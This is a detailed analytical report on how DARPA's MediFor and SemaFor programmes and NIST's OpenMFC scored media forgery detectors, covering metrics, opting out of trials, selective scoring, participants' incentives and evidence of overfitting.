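AUC does not depend on the share of fakes in the test, which helps when that share changes from year to year. But AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a detector in use runs at one, so NIST also reported correct detection at a 5% false alarm rate. The scorer finds the threshold at which a system flags 5% of the genuine images, then reports the share of fakes that score above it.

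### What AUC leaves out

Among video detectors in the 2020 test that didn't use the files' metadata, the best had an AUC of 0.921, but Fiscus and colleagues report that it caught only 26.9% of the fakes at a 5% false alarm rate. The AUC can still be high because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, including rates that no user would accept. To reach 0.921, the detector must have caught, on average, at least 95% of the fakes at false alarm rates above 5%. It could help an analyst who has time to check a lot of false alarms, but it would be a poor automatic filter.

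In the same year, a system for checking whether a photograph came from a claimed event had a slightly lower AUC of 0.909, but its detection rate at 5% false alarms was 53.3%, about twice as high. The two measures can also rank systems differently on the same task. On images blurred or smoothed all over, Honeywell's detector had the highest AUC, 0.802, but caught only 19.1% of the fakes at 5% false alarms, while a detector from Mayachitra with an AUC of 0.771 caught 29.3%.

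Even the 5% measure can be misleading about how well a detector would work outside the test, where fakes may be much rarer. Suppose a website checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 77% of fakes at a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 77 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine images, so only about 13% of its 572 alarms are right. If 19% of the images were fake, as in Part 1 of the 2018 test, about 78% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

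The website needs a much lower false alarm rate, because catching more fakes would hardly help. A detector that caught all 100 at the same false alarm rate would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that still caught 77% of the fakes would be right in almost 90% of its alarms, though most detectors catch fewer fakes as the threshold rises. Such low rates are also hard to measure. Part 1 of the 2018 test had about 14,000 genuine images, so a 0.1% rate would have meant about 14 false alarms, and a few more or fewer would have changed the measured rate noticeably.

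NIST's measures also didn't require teams to choose a threshold. The scorer used the answer key to find the threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate. A user has to set the threshold in advance. If they use the one from NIST's test, and the detector gives higher scores to their genuine photographs than it gave to NIST's, the false alarm rate will be above 5%.

### Locating the edits

For maps of suspicious pixels, NIST used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure behind the scores for the umbrella and the polar bear. It uses the same four counts as before, but of pixels instead of images:

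MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The score can also fall below 0, down to −1 for a system that marks exactly the wrong pixels.

Fiscus and colleagues illustrate the formula with a video example, where the task is to find the altered stretch of a recording. Suppose four of a recording's 16 frames were altered, and a system marks six frames, two of them correctly. Then TP is 2, FP is 4, FN is 2 and TN is 8, so the MCC is (16 − 8) / √2,880, or about 0.15. The system classified 10 of the 16 frames correctly. A system that marked nothing would classify 12 correctly, but NIST would give it an MCC of 0. The main reason to prefer MCC to plain accuracy is that most forgeries leave most of the picture unchanged, so a system can have high accuracy without finding any of the altered parts.

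NIST scored the maps generously in three ways. It ignored a narrow band around the edge of each altered region, so that a system did not lose points for a slightly misplaced border. It scored maps only for images that really were fake, so a system could mark areas of genuine photographs without lowering its MCC. The most important concession was in the threshold. Many systems return a map in shades of grey, and someone has to decide how dark a pixel must be before it counts as marked. NIST's 2019 plan describes three ways to decide:

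- "Actual" MCC uses one threshold that the team chose for all its maps.
- "Maximum" MCC uses the single threshold that gives the best result over the whole test, which the scorer finds from the answers.
- "Optimum" MCC uses the best threshold for each separate image, again found from the answers.

NIST made optimum MCC its primary measure. This is the Matthews correlation coefficient at whichever threshold gives the highest score against the correct answers. It is a reasonable way to find out whether a map contains any useful information, but an investigator with a suspicious photograph doesn't have the answers and can't tune the threshold to them. Even with that tuning, the best system in the 2020 container test reached only 0.247 for images.

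The results for finding altered stretches of video were much worse. On a set of 117 videos, the best score was 0.003, which is no better than guessing. Fiscus and colleagues' slides show one video with a score of 0.908, and anyone who saw only that example would overestimate how well the systems performed.

A system may detect that an image is fake but fail to locate the edit. Fiscus and colleagues ranked 24 types of edit by how well systems detected and located them. Images partly filled in by an AI generator were the seventh easiest to detect, but the filled-in areas were the hardest to locate.

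NIST used different measures for tracing an image's history. For the search task, it measured recall at 300, the share of a probe image's related images that a system returned in its top 300 results. For reconstructing the history, it measured graph similarity, which is twice the number of images and links that the system's graph shares with the true graph, divided by the number in the system's graph plus the number in the true graph.

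### Systems that declined to answer

Some forensic methods work only on some pictures. A program that checks whether light falls consistently on people's faces, for example, can't assess a photo of an empty beach. NIST therefore allowed systems to opt out of a trial (a single question, such as whether one image is fake). A system could also opt out of only detection or only localisation, or of certain areas within an image. Teams had to explain in writing how their system decided what to skip.

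For systems that opted out of some trials, NIST reported the score on all trials, the score on answered trials only, and the share of trials answered (the trial response rate). It needed all three because the two scores are unfair in different ways.

When systems were scored on all trials, a skipped image received a confidence score of 0, the same as an image the system was sure was genuine. Suppose a detector skips half the images at random, ranks the other half perfectly and gives them all scores above 0. Its AUC is 1.0 on the answered trials but only 0.625 on all trials, because the skipped fakes rank below every genuine image it answered. Most investigators, however, would rather hear "can't tell" than a confident wrong answer.

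If only answered trials are scored, a team can raise its score by skipping difficult ones. Reporting the response rate makes this visible, since an AUC of 0.99 on 5% of the images is much less impressive than the same AUC on 95%. NIST also counted crashes as answers, so a team could not improve its response record by having its software fail on hard images.

Opting out affected systems differently in 2020. Kitware's splice detector skipped only 4% of its trials, and its AUC was 0.653 on the rest, compared with 0.603 on all of them. The leading video detector skipped 32%, but its AUC was about 0.921 on both sets. Most of the videos it skipped were probably genuine, because many skipped fakes with scores of 0 would have made its AUC on all trials much lower. Skipping most trials did not guarantee a high AUC, since one system for matching videos to cameras skipped 83% and had an AUC of only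 0.689 on the rest.

### The 2018 camera test

The largest gains from opting out were in a July 2018 MediFor test, where systems had to judge whether a particular camera had taken a picture or video, given other material from that camera. Taspinar, Mohanty and Memon (2019) report their own team's results in *Source Camera Attribution of Multi-Format Devices*. Their method used the sensor's noise pattern, and the hard part was matching images with videos, because cameras often shrink or crop the picture when they record video.

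| Material from the known camera | Item in question | AUC, all trials | AUC, answered trials | Detection at 5% false alarms, all trials | Detection at 5% false alarms, answered trials | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Image | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 58% |
| Video | Image | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Video | Video | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 62% |

In the image-to-image test, the team came first both with and without opting out. Leaving out 42% of the trials took its system from good to nearly perfect, so the system could evidently predict fairly well which trials it would get wrong. It detected roughly 47% of the matches among the trials it skipped, which the 0.99 score excludes. This estimate assumes that the system skipped matching and non-matching pairs at the same rate and that the threshold stayed about the same.

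How good that score is depends on the use. A police laboratory with 100 photographs might be happy with nearly perfect answers on 58 of them, but the 42 left unanswered may be the ones that matter. Taspinar and colleagues note that DARPA's material included dim, resized, cropped and tampered items, and that their error rates were higher on it than on their own unprocessed images and videos. If the system tended to skip such items, a forger could keep it from giving an answer by damaging the picture a little more.

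The results are also hard to compare between teams. In the image-to-image test, nine teams took part when they had to answer every trial, and six when they could opt out of trials. Taspinar and colleagues beat the best other team's AUC by 0.07 on all trials and by 0.05 with opting out. But they give only their own response rate, so a rival with a lower score may have attempted harder images. To compare two systems fairly, an evaluator could score both on the trials that both answered, or plot how each system's accuracy changes as it answers more trials. In 2020, Fiscus and colleagues took a similar approach and plotted AUC against response rate with one point for each system, but this does not compare the systems on the same images.

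In the video-to-video test, Taspinar and colleagues ranked second of four by AUC. On all trials, their AUC was 0.10 lower than the leader's, but their detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 0.02 higher, so the order of the two depended on the measure. They also ranked first in the four tests that mixed images and video, but they were the only entrants.

### Selective scoring

A system could also specialise in one kind of edit. In NIST's selective scoring, the evaluator picks a type of manipulation, such as cloning, and scores systems only on that. The evaluator keeps all the genuine images and any fakes that contain a clone, even if they also contain other edits, and drops the other fakes. When scoring maps, NIST also ignores the areas altered by other edits, plus a small margin around them.

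NIST illustrated this with a street photograph. A manipulator had removed a truck with content-aware fill and cloned a first-floor window. One system's map had an MCC of 0.196 when scored against both edits. When the scorer counted only the cloned window, the same map had an MCC of 0.521, because the system no longer lost points for missing the truck's removal.

Selective scoring can reveal a detector that works well on only one kind of manipulation. Suppose a detector catches every clone but guesses on everything else, and only 5% of the fakes contain clones. Its AUC on the full test is about 0.53, barely better than guessing, although it would be valuable as part of a larger system. Guan and colleagues report that this happened with cropping in 2017. On the full set of images, the systems' ROC curves lay close together near the line for guessing, but on cropped images alone, two systems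 did clearly better than the rest. The MediFor teams that combined many detectors needed to know which ones were good at particular manipulations. Selective scoring also let NIST test for many such strengths with a single test set.

Selective scoring does not control for other factors, as Fiscus and colleagues acknowledge. A cropped image may also contain a splice, and a system that detects the splice gets credit for detecting the crop. NIST's special studies addressed this by including a condition in which the only edit in each fake was the one under study, but they covered only a few operations.

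Smaller subsets also make scores less certain. NIST's 2019 plan includes sample output from its scoring software for a basic clone detector. The detector's AUC was 0.680 on the full sample (confidence interval 0.621 to 0.735), 0.678 for objects removed with content-aware fill (0.586 to 0.774), and 0.788 for objects covered with material copied from the image (0.687 to 0.886). One would expect a clone detector to do better on copied material, but the two subset intervals overlapped, and each was more than 50% wider than the interval for the full sample.

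The most serious problem is that there are so many scores to choose from. For 2020, Fiscus and colleagues list 17 types of manipulation for selective scoring and 82 image detection systems, which allows almost 1,400 scores. Some of them will be high by luck. Guan and colleagues also describe how performers could use the scoring software to define their own subsets. A team that searches through enough subsets will probably find one that makes its system look better than it is.

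A single score can also reflect both opting out and selective scoring. In 2020, Kitware had the highest AUC, 0.954, on images with edits that imitate processing by social media sites, but its system answered only 27% of the trials on those images. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle an ordinary collection of suspicious images.

NIST had a rule that could have limited this kind of selection. In its 2019 plan, it asked each team to label its single best system as primary and any others as contrastive. A team that names its best system before seeing the scores can't pick the luckiest one afterwards. But the 2020 slides gave the highest scores among all entries, not only the primary ones, and Mayachitra alone had entered 34 image manipulation systems. Evaluators could extend the rule to specialists by having each team declare in advance which edits its system is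 designed to find. A high selective score would then confirm the team's prediction, and the score on the full test would still show how narrow the system was.

### How SemaFor scored its systems

SemaFor's systems had to answer several kinds of question, and its evaluators used simpler measures. Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*, describe an evaluation of 111 tasks across images, video, audio and text. Cassani led SemaFor's testing for Aptima. The tasks fell into three groups:

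- Detection: has someone manipulated or generated this item?
- Attribution: who or what made it?
- Characterisation: what was it meant to do, or what effect might it have?

Christodorescu and colleagues add a fourth job, producing evidence that supports the other answers. They explain that attribution matters to the US government partly because its legal powers to respond may depend on who made the fake. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* defines attribution as inferring whether an item comes from a particular organisation or individual. Cassani and colleagues' definition also includes identifying the AI model that generated the item, which is a different problem because a system that can identify the model may be unable to identify the person who used it.

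The evaluators mainly used two measures. Probability of detection is the share of manipulated items that a system identified correctly, which is the detection rate under another name. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's success on each of the two classes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

If a test has 90 genuine items and 10 fakes, a system that labels everything genuine is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, because it labels all the genuine items correctly but none of the fakes. Unlike AUC, balanced accuracy requires a verdict on each item, so a badly chosen threshold lowers the score.

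Cassani and colleagues report a probability of detection of 0.47 for images with pasted-in material and an average of 0.71 for deepfake video. Both figures are very hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, which the paper doesn't give with them, because a system that called every item fake would have a probability of detection of 1. Catching 47% of pasted images would be no better than guessing if the systems also flagged 47% of genuine images. With 5% false alarms, it would be about as good as the result of one of the two leading image detectors in MediFor's 2020 test, which caught 43.6% of all types of fake at the same false alarm rate.

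The rest of the published results are mostly in words rather than numbers. The systems were very good at recognising wholly AI-generated images. They did consistently well on synthetic audio, but less well on recordings processed to hide their origin and on audio from certain generators. Video was harder, particularly video from newer generators. In characterisation, some systems did well at choosing between two labels, such as two categories of audience, but systems had trouble working out intent or recognising a genuine item in a misleading context. The hardest tasks required systems to combine information from different media, for example to notice that a picture did not fit its caption.

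The weakness on pasted material is consistent with the 2020 ranking of 24 edits, in which splices were the third hardest to detect. Because of this weakness, an average over many tasks would have summarized SemaFor poorly, since a system could do very well on AI-generated pictures and miss half of the ordinary cut-and-paste forgeries.

SemaFor's evaluators also collected results from more than 300 people on the same kinds of problem, which helps to put the systems' scores in context. A detector that is right 70% of the time may be worth using if people are right 50% of the time, but not if they are right 90% of the time. The evaluators also gave early versions of the tools to users in defence, law enforcement and other fields, to see whether they understood the outputs and could fit them into their work. *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, by Cassani, Bautista and colleagues,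 also reports on 111 tasks and likewise concludes that detection tools need to explain their results and take account of context.

The older programme, though, is easier for outsiders to check. NIST published scores by team, along with the formulas, the scoring software and many of the response rates. SemaFor's published summary covers more kinds of fake, but readers can't use it to work out how often a system with a score of 0.71 would flag a genuine video as fake.

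## What did participants stand to gain or lose?

A team building detectors for SemaFor could earn about $11 million over four years, while a team that entered OpenMFC got free data and a place on a leaderboard.

### DARPA's contracts

DARPA received 37 proposals for SemaFor and announced 11 teams. SRI's contract was worth up to $11 million (ExecutiveBiz, *SRI International Selected to Participate in DARPA's Semantic Forensics Research Project*), and Kitware's $11.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Kitware to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat disinformation*, 2020). PAR's original contract for data and evaluation was also worth $11.9 million, so DARPA planned to spend about as much on testing as on one of its four detector teams.

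In return, the detector teams had to deliver working software in containers, explain their algorithms to the team building the combined system, and attend hackathons and meetings of the lead researchers. DARPA told bidders that each hackathon would last a week, and Turek planned for the challenge setters to present the teams with new kinds of forgery at these events. The evaluator analysed the scores and hosted the lead researchers' meetings, so the teams probably heard their results discussed in front of DARPA and their rivals.

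These duties made it hard for a team to hide a weak detector, since it could not skip an evaluation it expected to do badly in. But they also gave each team a reason to work on whatever the next evaluation would measure and neglect anything it would not. DARPA told bidders that the agencies adopting the tools would probably want answers in nearly real time and might care a lot about computing needs. But DARPA set no targets for processing time or computing, so a team could score well with a detector too slow to use.

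The combined system gave the teams some reason to cooperate. If one detector catches pasted objects and another catches synthetic faces, the combined system is better with both, so neither team has to beat the other to be useful. Turek therefore asked for calibrated scores, so that a 0.6 would mean the same thing from any detector. The team building the combined system, later led by Lockheed Martin, was also to supply the computers for the evaluations, so the detectors probably ran on Lockheed Martin's machines even though PAR or Aptima was in charge of the testing.

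Turek set these targets for SemaFor's three phases:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes detected | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Accuracy in ranking items by malice | 70% | 80% | 85% |

The tasks were to get harder at the same time, moving from single news articles to collections of articles about one event. The final detection target was ambitious. *OpenMFC 2020-2021 Results* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that in MediFor's 2019 test of image detectors, the highest detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate was 45.6%.

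It is unclear whether a team that missed its targets could lose its funding. DARPA described its research goals in the public solicitation notices for MediFor (DARPA-BAA-15-58) and SemaFor (HR001119S0085), but did not mention any link between scores and continued funding. Turek did not mention one in his briefing either.

DARPA could have stopped paying a team fairly easily, because it committed only part of the money at the start. SRI got $1.7 million of its possible $11 million, enough for about seven months at an even rate of spending, and DARPA planned an evaluation every eight months. DARPA may have wanted to see results before it paid for more, but the split may simply reflect the way the government pays for work that lasts several years. PAR had no detector to score, yet it got a similar share, $1.5 million of $11.9 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Selects PAR Subsidiary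 for Media Semantic Tech Research Project* (2020). DARPA took that $1.5 million from its 2020 research budget.

The few published scores don't show whether DARPA dropped teams that missed its targets. Cassani and colleagues' detection rates of 0.47 for images with pasted-in material and 0.71 for deepfake video were both below the first-phase target of 0.80, and SemaFor still ran for about the four years DARPA had planned. However, the targets may have applied to broader averages, and a programme can run its full course even if the sponsor drops a team.

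Scores may also have affected a team's chances of winning later contracts. Kitware took part in MediFor and then won a SemaFor contract. Bids for SemaFor closed in November 2019, so DARPA could have considered the 2019 results, but it did not say whether it did.

The other possible reward was adoption of a team's tools. DARPA named intelligence agencies, parts of the Defense Department and law enforcement as the most likely users of SemaFor's tools, and social media companies as possible users. It also hired Accenture Federal Services to assess how well the tools would work for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which led US efforts against foreign disinformation. A team that hoped to supply such an agency had a reason to find its detector's faults early, because the agency would eventually run into them, but also a reason to keep those faults out of the published results.

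### NIST's terms for entrants

Outsiders who entered NIST's evaluations had no DARPA contract to lose. On its 2019 registration form, NIST described the evaluation as a collaboration, in which the government provided data and objective scoring and the entrants provided intellectual effort. Each team agreed to:

- learn the rules and follow them;
- develop or improve an algorithm that could process the required data;
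- send NIST the files it needed for scoring;
- attend the workshop, if there was one, and openly discuss its algorithm and research with the other entrants.

If a team did not do all four, NIST would reject its future registrations until the team was committed to taking part fully. The ban covered every technology evaluation run by the same NIST group, including those outside media forensics.

The duty to submit results discourages teams from taking the data and leaving. It also discourages teams with weak detectors from dropping out, which would make the published results look better than they should. Suppose ten teams enter, and their detectors would catch from 10% to 55% of the fakes, in steps of five percentage points. The average is 32.5%. If the five weakest teams withdraw, the published average rises to 45%, although no detector has improved. The threat of a ban only works on teams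 that want to come back, so it does little to deter a company that needs the data only once.

Requiring participants to discuss their methods discourages secrecy. This was especially useful in take-home tests, where a team could have judged the images by eye. Other researchers at the workshop could ask how the team had produced its answers, and it would have had trouble describing an algorithm. But the requirement might also keep out a company that planned to sell its detector and did not want to explain it to competitors.

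NIST also barred teams from publicly comparing their results with another team's until those results had appeared outside the workshop. The rule stopped companies from advertising that they had beaten a named rival, and it made entering less risky for teams with experimental systems.

Teams could do whatever they wished with their own results, which made the ban on comparisons less helpful to the public. A team could pick the type of edit on which its detector did best and announce an AUC of 0.95. Readers couldn't tell whether rivals had scored higher on the same edits until someone published the rivals' scores. NIST could have prevented this by publishing every team's main scores at once, or by requiring teams that quoted a score on a subset to also quote their score on the full test.

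Finally, teams could not present the results as an endorsement of their system or as official findings of the US government. A company could still truthfully tell customers that NIST had measured its system's AUC, and some customers might mistake that for an endorsement.

### OpenMFC without funding

When NIST opened the evaluation to the world in 2020, it offered no money but made entering much easier. *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that MediFor's container requirement had made it hard to enrol outside teams. OpenMFC was a take-home evaluation, so entrants didn't have to package their code or worry about giving away intellectual property. The leaderboard updated with every submission.

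In the first round, 224 researchers received the data and 59 participants registered. In their account of the results, Guan and colleagues do not say how many of the 59 submitted anything. They describe two teams for the main image task, whom they identify only by number. One was a former DARPA performer.

The scores from public teams were well below the best MediFor scores on the same data:

| Task | Measure | Best public team in OpenMFC | Best in MediFor |
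|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting manipulated images | AUC | 0.62 | 0.866 |
| Locating the edits | MCC | 0.055 | 0.224 |
| Detecting images altered by AI generators | AUC | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The 0.62 excludes the former performer, whose detector had an AUC of 0.81 without training on the test images. We can learn little about unfunded work from that score, because DARPA had funded the team's earlier research, and Guan and colleagues report the same 0.81 as the team's result in the 2019 MediFor test. The team also reached 0.99, but only after NIST had released the test images and their answers and the team had trained on them.

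It would be a mistake to put the whole gap down to money. DARPA had picked its teams from a field of bidders and given them years of data and feedback. There were also more of them. The 0.866 was the best of 47 systems from 13 teams, and the best of 47 will usually beat the best of a handful even if the typical system is no better. Still, the public teams themselves said that money was a problem. Guan and colleagues collected their complaints in webinars and other conversations:

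- Editing tools were multiplying and changing too fast to keep up with.
- Researchers could give only limited time to an evaluation without funding or other support.
- Training data was complex and hard to collect.
- Teams did not always have the range of technical skills the work required.

More money would have helped with at least the last three, since a funded team can pay for staff time, data and specialists. NIST instead tried to reduce the work. For the next round, it planned training data with answers, an online tool for analysing results, and an easier task in which systems only had to detect splices. It also added tasks on deepfakes and on messages hidden in images, partly to match current interests in the field.

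These changes were sensible, but they also show how an evaluator can come to depend on volunteers. DARPA could require its contractors to take a hard or tedious test, while NIST had to attract people. Guan and colleagues write that OpenMFC's aims included engaging more researchers and expanding NIST's influence worldwide. An evaluator in this position has a reason to make its test easier and more fashionable, even when a harder one would be more informative. NIST reduced this problem by keeping the general task when it added the splice task.

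Other organisers offered some money. Facebook offered prizes in its deepfake contest, and DARPA reports that DSRI was to award research grants to AI FORCE participants and announce them at academic conferences. Rewards like these cost the sponsor much less than contracts, but teams have to pay for their work before they know whether they will win anything.

### What stayed unpublished

To work on SemaFor, contractors gave up some freedom to publish. Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* reports that DARPA planned to treat the programme's activities as controlled technical information, which is unclassified but which contractors may not share with outsiders. DARPA's reason was that the details could reveal government systems' capabilities and vulnerabilities.

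The basic algorithms were exempt because DARPA regarded them as advances in the science. An algorithm might become controlled once someone trained it for a particular military or government purpose. A university team could therefore publish a new way of spotting mismatched earrings, for example, but might have to withhold details of a version trained for an intelligence agency and of the fakes it missed.

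There is a good case for this kind of secrecy. Guan and colleagues warn that if forensic systems become too exposed, forgers will learn how to hide their traces. A list of the edits that a detector misses helps the team repairing it, but it also helps anyone who wants to fool it. Outsiders, however, need the same list to judge whether the detector works. A secrecy rule therefore also hides weaknesses from taxpayers and possible buyers, and it would let a sponsor keep an embarrassing result private without giving any other reason.

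DARPA tried to be more open with its data and tools. Turek wanted an evaluator whose data could go to other researchers while the programme was running, and DARPA later put many of the tools in a public open-source catalogue. Outsiders can use the tools to run their own tests, which is in some ways better than reading someone else's scores. But a released tool may differ from the version that SemaFor's evaluators tested, and outsiders can't repeat a test without the same probes.

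With an evaluation every eight months for four years, SemaFor should have had about six rounds of results. But its public summaries give no scores by team, so outsiders can't see how any one detector's performance changed between rounds.

MediFor published much more, but also left gaps. Guan and colleagues report that systems did slightly better on released test data than on sequestered data of the same kind, but give no figures. Their workshop slides also replace team names with numbers in the 2018 results on AI-generated fakes. Anonymity may make teams more willing to enter a test they might do badly in, but it also prevents customers from finding out which company made a good detector.

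### Aptima's two roles

In May 2025, eight months after SemaFor ended, Aptima announced that DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office had hired it to help bring media forensics tools to market. Aptima said it would draw on its role as SemaFor's test and evaluation lead. According to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, the company has to identify possible markets, develop prototypes for use outside military and classified settings, and plan how to work with government, civil society and business.

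SemaFor barred its evaluator from development work, which would have ruled out some of this during the programme, but the ban did not apply afterwards. Nothing suggests that DARPA or Aptima broke it.

But an evaluator can have a conflict of interest before it signs a contract. If it expects to sell the tools it is testing, it gains from high scores and from choosing tests on which the most marketable tools do well. There is no public evidence that Aptima expected the work while it was scoring systems, or that it scored them generously. Cassani, who led testing at Aptima, published some unflattering results with colleagues, including the low detection rate for pasted-in material. A company trying to inflate the tools' reputation would probably have left that out.

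Aptima was a reasonable company to hire if DARPA wanted the tools in use quickly. As the evaluator, it had seen tools from every detector team, knew which kinds of fake each one missed, and had watched people in defence and law enforcement try early versions. Nobody else knew all this as well. Kitware or SRI would have known their own detectors better but would have had an obvious reason to favour them. A company from outside the programme would have had to learn everything from scratch, and might have sold tools for jobs they did badly.

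However, Aptima can no longer act as a neutral judge of those tools. A newsroom or police force thinking of buying one would need a new test by an organisation that gains nothing from the sale. DSRI is an obvious candidate, since testing products is its main business. But the field is small, and people from SemaFor's contractors, including Aptima, helped organise the recent audio and video challenges that DSRI supported.

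## Did systems overfit to the challenge data?

A newsroom that buys a forgery detector needs it to work on photographs that NIST's data team never touched. A high score in the challenge is poor evidence of that if the detector overfitted to the challenge data. The word "overfitting" covers four different problems:

| Problem | How it raises the score | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising items | The detector trained on the test images and their answers | New images from the same data team |
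| Tuning to feedback | The team tried many versions on the test and kept those that scored well | New images from the same data team |
| Learning the data team's habits | The detector recognises the forgers' routine instead of the forgery | Forgeries by other people |
| Overlapping data | The training data contained near copies of test images | The same test without the near copies |

Keeping test data secret makes it hard for a detector to memorise items or for its developers to tune it to feedback. But if the same people made all the data, a detector can still learn their habits, so it can pass a strictly secret test and then fail in a newsroom.

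### The 2017 retest

NIST tested the teams' systems in 2017, released Part 1 of the test data with the answers, and then tested systems again. It published scores for Part 1 and for a larger set, which it labelled "NC17 Eval" and did not release. Each figure below is the best score by any system. The last column is for tests on new images and videos a year later.

| Task and measure | Part 1, before release | Part 1, after release | Larger set, before | Larger set, after | 2018 Part 1 |
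|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting manipulated images (AUC) | 0.688 | 0.822 | 0.696 | 0.858 | 0.837 |
| Detecting that one image contains part of another (AUC) | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.795 | 0.863 | 0.767 |
| Finding related images (recall) | 0.689 | 0.782 | 0.649 | 0.688 | 0.882 |
| Locating edits in images (MCC) | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.009 | not given | 0.258 |
| Detecting manipulated videos (AUC) | not given | not given | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.594 |

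If the teams had only memorised Part 1, scores should have risen mainly on Part 1. For image detection, the best AUC rose more on the larger set (0.162) than on Part 1 (0.134). Splice detection also improved slightly more on the larger set. Only the search for related images improved more on Part 1, as we would expect from memorisation, with recall up by 0.093 on Part 1 and 0.039 on the larger set.

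NIST's figures conflict on whether the larger set included Part 1, which matters here. NIST (2017) counted about 10,000 images in the whole 2017 test, 4,077 of them in Part 1. NIST later listed 6,000 images in the larger set, which is about what remains without Part 1. But it also listed 1,083 videos, the total for the whole test including Part 1.

The image figures for the larger set probably exclude Part 1, judging by the scores for locating edits. Part 1 made up about 40% of the whole test, so a system that scored 0.082 on Part 1 and zero on everything else would average about 0.03 overall. The best score on the larger set was 0.009. Other explanations are possible, such as a typing error or a leading system that NIST scored only on Part 1.

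If the whole-test scores do include Part 1, the case for overfitting in the search task becomes stronger. By NIST's count, 992 of the 2,991 probes for that task were in Part 1. Recall rose by 0.093 on Part 1 but by only 0.039 on the whole test, so it must have risen by only about 0.012 on the remaining probes, assuming the same system was best each time.

The table's main weakness is that it does not show whether the same system achieved both top scores. Suppose one detector memorised Part 1 and scored 0.82 there but only 0.70 on the larger set, while another that had not overfit scored 0.81 and 0.86. The table would show 0.82 and 0.86, hiding the first detector's overfitting. To measure overfitting, NIST would have had to publish both scores for each system.

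Picking the best of many systems also raises the top score by luck, but too little to explain the gains in image detection. Suppose Part 1 had 1,000 fakes and 3,000 genuine images, and twenty equally good detectors each had a true AUC of 0.70. Chance would typically move each measured score by about 0.01, so the highest of the twenty would be about 0.72. Families of similar images would make the scores vary more, but hardly enough to produce a rise of 0.13 or more.

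The systems evidently got better at judging the data team's images. Their builders had more time, more examples and, in Part 1, a new set of answers to check their work against, any of which could have helped. Teams had probably also received the images in the larger set, though not the answers. Because the same forgers had made both sets, a detector that learned their habits would have improved on both.

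The 2018 column, which shows scores on new images, gives a little evidence about overfitting. For image detection, the best AUC was 0.837, close to the retest scores, so most of the improvement can't have come from memorising 2017 images. For splice detection, the best score fell to 0.767, about its initial level. Either the 2018 splices were harder or the earlier gains did not carry over to new images.

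### Scores from 2017 to 2020

The best AUC for image detection rose for two years and then fell:

| Year | Best AUC on Part 1 | Images in Part 1 | Journals they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.688 | about 4,000 | 406 |
| 2018 | 0.837 | about 17,000 | 758 |
| 2019 | 0.866 | about 16,000 | 1,383 |
| 2020 | 0.814 | about 20,000 | 2,536 |

The last drop, in 2020, doesn't necessarily mean that detectors had overfitted to the first three years. They could have improved steadily and still scored lower, because NIST made the data more difficult each time. Guan and colleagues warn that comparing years is "not apples to apples" for this reason. The 2017 forgeries used a limited range of edits. NIST then chose the 2018 journals to cover most of the edits it wanted to test, and it added new kinds of manipulation in later years.

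An evaluator can separate the two effects by running old detectors on new data. If the best 2019 detector had scored 0.75 on the 2020 images, the 2020 winner's 0.814 would be clear progress on a harder test. If it had scored 0.85, the newer detectors would have been worse. Containers make this comparison easy because the evaluator already has last year's software. Fiscus and colleagues charted scores by year, but each year's systems were tested on that year's data.

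One result comes close to the missing comparison. The best container entry for locating edits in 2020 scored 0.247, compared with a best score of 0.224 in 2019, and was dated a year before the test. If the date is right, year-old software did as well on new images as the leading system had done on the old ones. That is evidence against memorising, at least for this detector. It also suggests that the field had made little progress in locating edits over that year.

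Scores on the secret data would be even more useful, but the yearly results above are all for Part 1. NIST reported a slight advantage on released data, without giving figures. That is consistent with the 2017 retest, in which overfitting to particular items was at most a modest factor.

Reusing a released test is much riskier. *Open Media Forensics Challenge 2020* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) proposed ranking entrants on the 2019 Part 1 images and giving them the 2017 and 2018 test sets for development. As the previous section described, one team's AUC on the 2019 images rose from 0.81 to 0.99 when it trained on them. Guan and colleagues compare the 0.99 with the 0.87 from 2019 on one slide as if the two were comparable, and only the next slide shows the team's results with and without that training. A reader who saw only the leaderboard would think that a team had nearly solved the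 problem.

### Signs that detectors learned the data team's habits

The best AUC for video detection rose suspiciously fast, from 0.594 in 2018, little better than guessing, to 0.999 in 2019. Guan and colleagues group the systems that used only the video with those that also read the file's metadata, so the 0.999 may have come from one that read metadata.

According to Fiscus and colleagues, the best 2020 detector that used metadata had an AUC of 0.987 and caught 93.9% of fakes at a 5% false alarm rate, while the best detector without it caught 26.9%. The winning software was dated 4 September 2019, about six months before NIST issued the 2020 test data, so it can't have memorised those videos or been tuned to scores on them.

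A detector may have learned how the data team worked. Editing software usually organises a video file differently from a camera, so, as with photographs, a detector might recognise the team's editing process without analysing the picture. That difference is a legitimate clue and might be useful in court, but a forger can rewrite a file's metadata, and a website can replace it when someone uploads a genuine video.

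The image results contain a similar hint. One of the two leading detectors in 2020, from a team listed as Purdue_Polimi, had an AUC of 0.81. The detector's name includes "qmatrix", which probably refers to the quantisation matrix, the table of compression settings in a JPEG file. If so, a detector focused on how an image had been saved did about as well as the best in the field. That would also help explain why systems did best on heavily compressed images. However, the name is weak evidence, and compression settings can reveal real forgeries too.

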